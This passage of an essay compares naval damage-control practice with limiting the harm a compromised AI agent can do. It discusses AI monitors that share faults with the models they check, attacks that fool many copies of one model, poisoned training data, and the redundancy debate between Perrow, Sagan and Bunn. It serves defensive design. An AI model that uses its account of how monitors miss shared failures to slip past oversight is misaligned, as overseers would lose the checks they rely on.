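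Some ships do endanger outsiders. *Human Errors and Oil Pollution from Tankers* (Arsenie and Hanzu-Pazara, 2008) discusses how mistakes aboard tankers can damage the environment. A tanker's double hull is a better model for agents than an ordinary bulkhead because it helps keep the oil in as well as the sea out. The subdivision index is a worse model because it measures only whether the ship survives, and an agent can leak 20,000 records while still working perfectly.

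An operator that ignores outsiders' losses may also spend too little on safety. Suppose a control costs the shop £8,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would cost the shop £500,000 and its customers £1 million. The shop would turn the control down if it counted only its own expected saving of £5,000 a year. Including the customers' losses raises the expected saving to £15,000 a year, which makes the control worth buying. An estimate of the blast radius should therefore include other people's losses, and a contract or a law may be necessary to make the operator take them into account.

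### Responders that share the fault

A ship's crew have a reason to notice damage because their lives depend on the ship. Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, but the monitors have no comparable reason to notice a failure, and they may even fail in the same way as the models they monitor.

Kim and colleagues showed how this can happen when one model grades another. The grader marks an answer correct if it matches the grader's own answer, so it approves any mistake it shares. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

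Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 mistakes, and an AI checker would get 40 of those cases wrong too. If each case has three possible wrong answers and the two models choose among them independently, the checker will approve about 13 of the mistakes. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those 40 cases, it will approve 24.

Using another company's model as the checker helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that an attack that fools one model may also work on others, and that different models may have learned from the same poisoned data. The models also judge the work against instructions they didn't write and cannot question, so if the shop's refund policy is wrong, five different models may all approve refunds that follow it.

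Human defenders also share faults, and some are disloyal. Bunn considers five guards facing three attackers. If one guard secretly sides with the attackers, the other four are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards would make little difference. The larger force is safer because one guard's disloyalty usually doesn't make the others much more likely to be disloyal. With 20 copies of a model, a message that fools one may fool all 20. A rule that two guards must agree fails in the same way if both are the same model.

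AI responders are still useful if they can tighten an agent's restrictions but can't relax them or dismiss alarms. A responder that shares the agent's fault may still miss an attack, but it can't give the attacker more access.

### When extra safeguards add risk

Adding safeguards can cause accidents, because a backup adds another part and so more ways for things to go wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He used the term "normal accidents" for those in which small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can understand them. He expected such accidents in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and have little slack between them.

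Perrow also thought that people could respond to safer equipment by taking more risks. *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia article about his work, gives the example of truck drivers who drove faster on mountain roads when they had better brakes. The British government did something similar when it let ships with good bulkheads carry fewer lifeboats. A company that installs a good sandbox may likewise feel safe giving its agent more access. To guard against this, managers can decide the largest loss they will accept before they add the safeguard, and keep to that limit afterwards.

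The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to nuclear weapons and later to the guards who protect nuclear sites. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan warned that adding more safety devices and checks can complicate a system and make its operators overconfident. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the September 11 attacks, he argued that more guards could mean less security, because one cause could disable several guards at once, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers who felt protected might take more risks.

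Bunn's reply tests the second reason with some simple mathematics. If each of *n* guards independently has a probability *e* of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

A single guard has a 75% chance of stopping the attack. Sagan assumed that each extra guard would reduce every guard's effectiveness, *e*, by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried reducing *e* by 15% or 5% of its previous value for each extra guard. The table shows the chance that the whole force stops the attack.

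| Guards | *e* falls by 15 points each time | *e* falls by 15% each time | *e* falls by 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the force useless, while under the mildest assumption, extra guards help until an attack has almost no chance of succeeding. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed measuring the effect in exercises. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three reasons, but its results also depend on its assumptions.

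Operators could measure this effect by showing two groups of staff the same dangerous commands and telling only one group that an AI filter had already checked the commands. If that group caught far fewer, the filter would be making the staff less careful.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues were more optimistic. They studied organisations with very good safety records, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited those records to expertise, constant attention to problems, and duplicated checks. On a carrier, for example, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

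Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the optimists. Under Perrow's theory, commercial aircraft are more prone to accidents than mines, but aircraft have a very good safety record and mining has historically been very dangerous. The optimists studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the crew could postpone flying in bad weather. They also chose organisations with good safety records, so they could not show that the practices they saw had caused those records.

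Leveson and colleagues accept that backups can add complexity and encourage risk-taking. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, managers relied partly on a second seal to hold if the first failed, and both failed. But backups are only one way to make a system safer, and often one of the least effective. Designers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and limited the interactions between them.

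This is the best answer to Perrow and Sagan, because the main methods for limiting an agent's damage are of this kind. Removing a credential that the agent doesn't need simplifies the system, while adding a third AI filter complicates it and may miss the same attacks as the first two. Dividing one agent into three adds parts, but each has a simpler job, and they can exchange only a short form. An operator should usually remove access first, then divide what remains, and add more checks last.

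The debate has continued for decades without a clear winner. *Machine Failing* (2024) criticizes research on military accidents for still being preoccupied with it, and argues that choices made during software development can set users up to fail. Whether a particular safeguard removes a danger or only adds another part to the system matters more to an operator than which school is right in general.

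### Which naval lessons to keep

These objections weaken the naval lessons about walls, openings and drills the least. Lessons that assume failures happen separately, or that rely on how often they happened in the past, need the most care.

| Naval practice | Does it carry over? | What an agent's operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the openings between compartments | Yes | Remove shared keys and services, then test for any that remain |
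| Test hulls with real explosions | Yes | Hire attackers who adapt to the defences |
| Drill the crew before an accident | Yes | Practise without warning, at night and with some tools broken |
| Survive the flooding of any two adjoining compartments | With changes | Assume that all agents on the same model can fail together |
| Close more doors as danger grows | With changes | Let software tighten the restrictions, because people are too slow |
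| Keep the water out | With changes | Keep data and harmful commands in as well |
| Station repair parties in different parts of the ship | With changes | Use responders that work differently from the agent |
| Estimate future damage from past accidents | It misleads when there are attackers | Choose an attacker that the system must withstand |
| Rely on the crew to recognise flooding | It misleads | Compare totals with independent records |
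| Keep the ship fighting | It usually misleads | Stop the agent wherever stopping is safe |

The last practice could do the most harm if an operator copied it without thinking. Navies admire crews who keep a burning ship in action, because losing the ship may mean losing hundreds of lives or a battle. The shop gains very little by keeping a compromised agent at work, and every extra minute may expose another customer's details.
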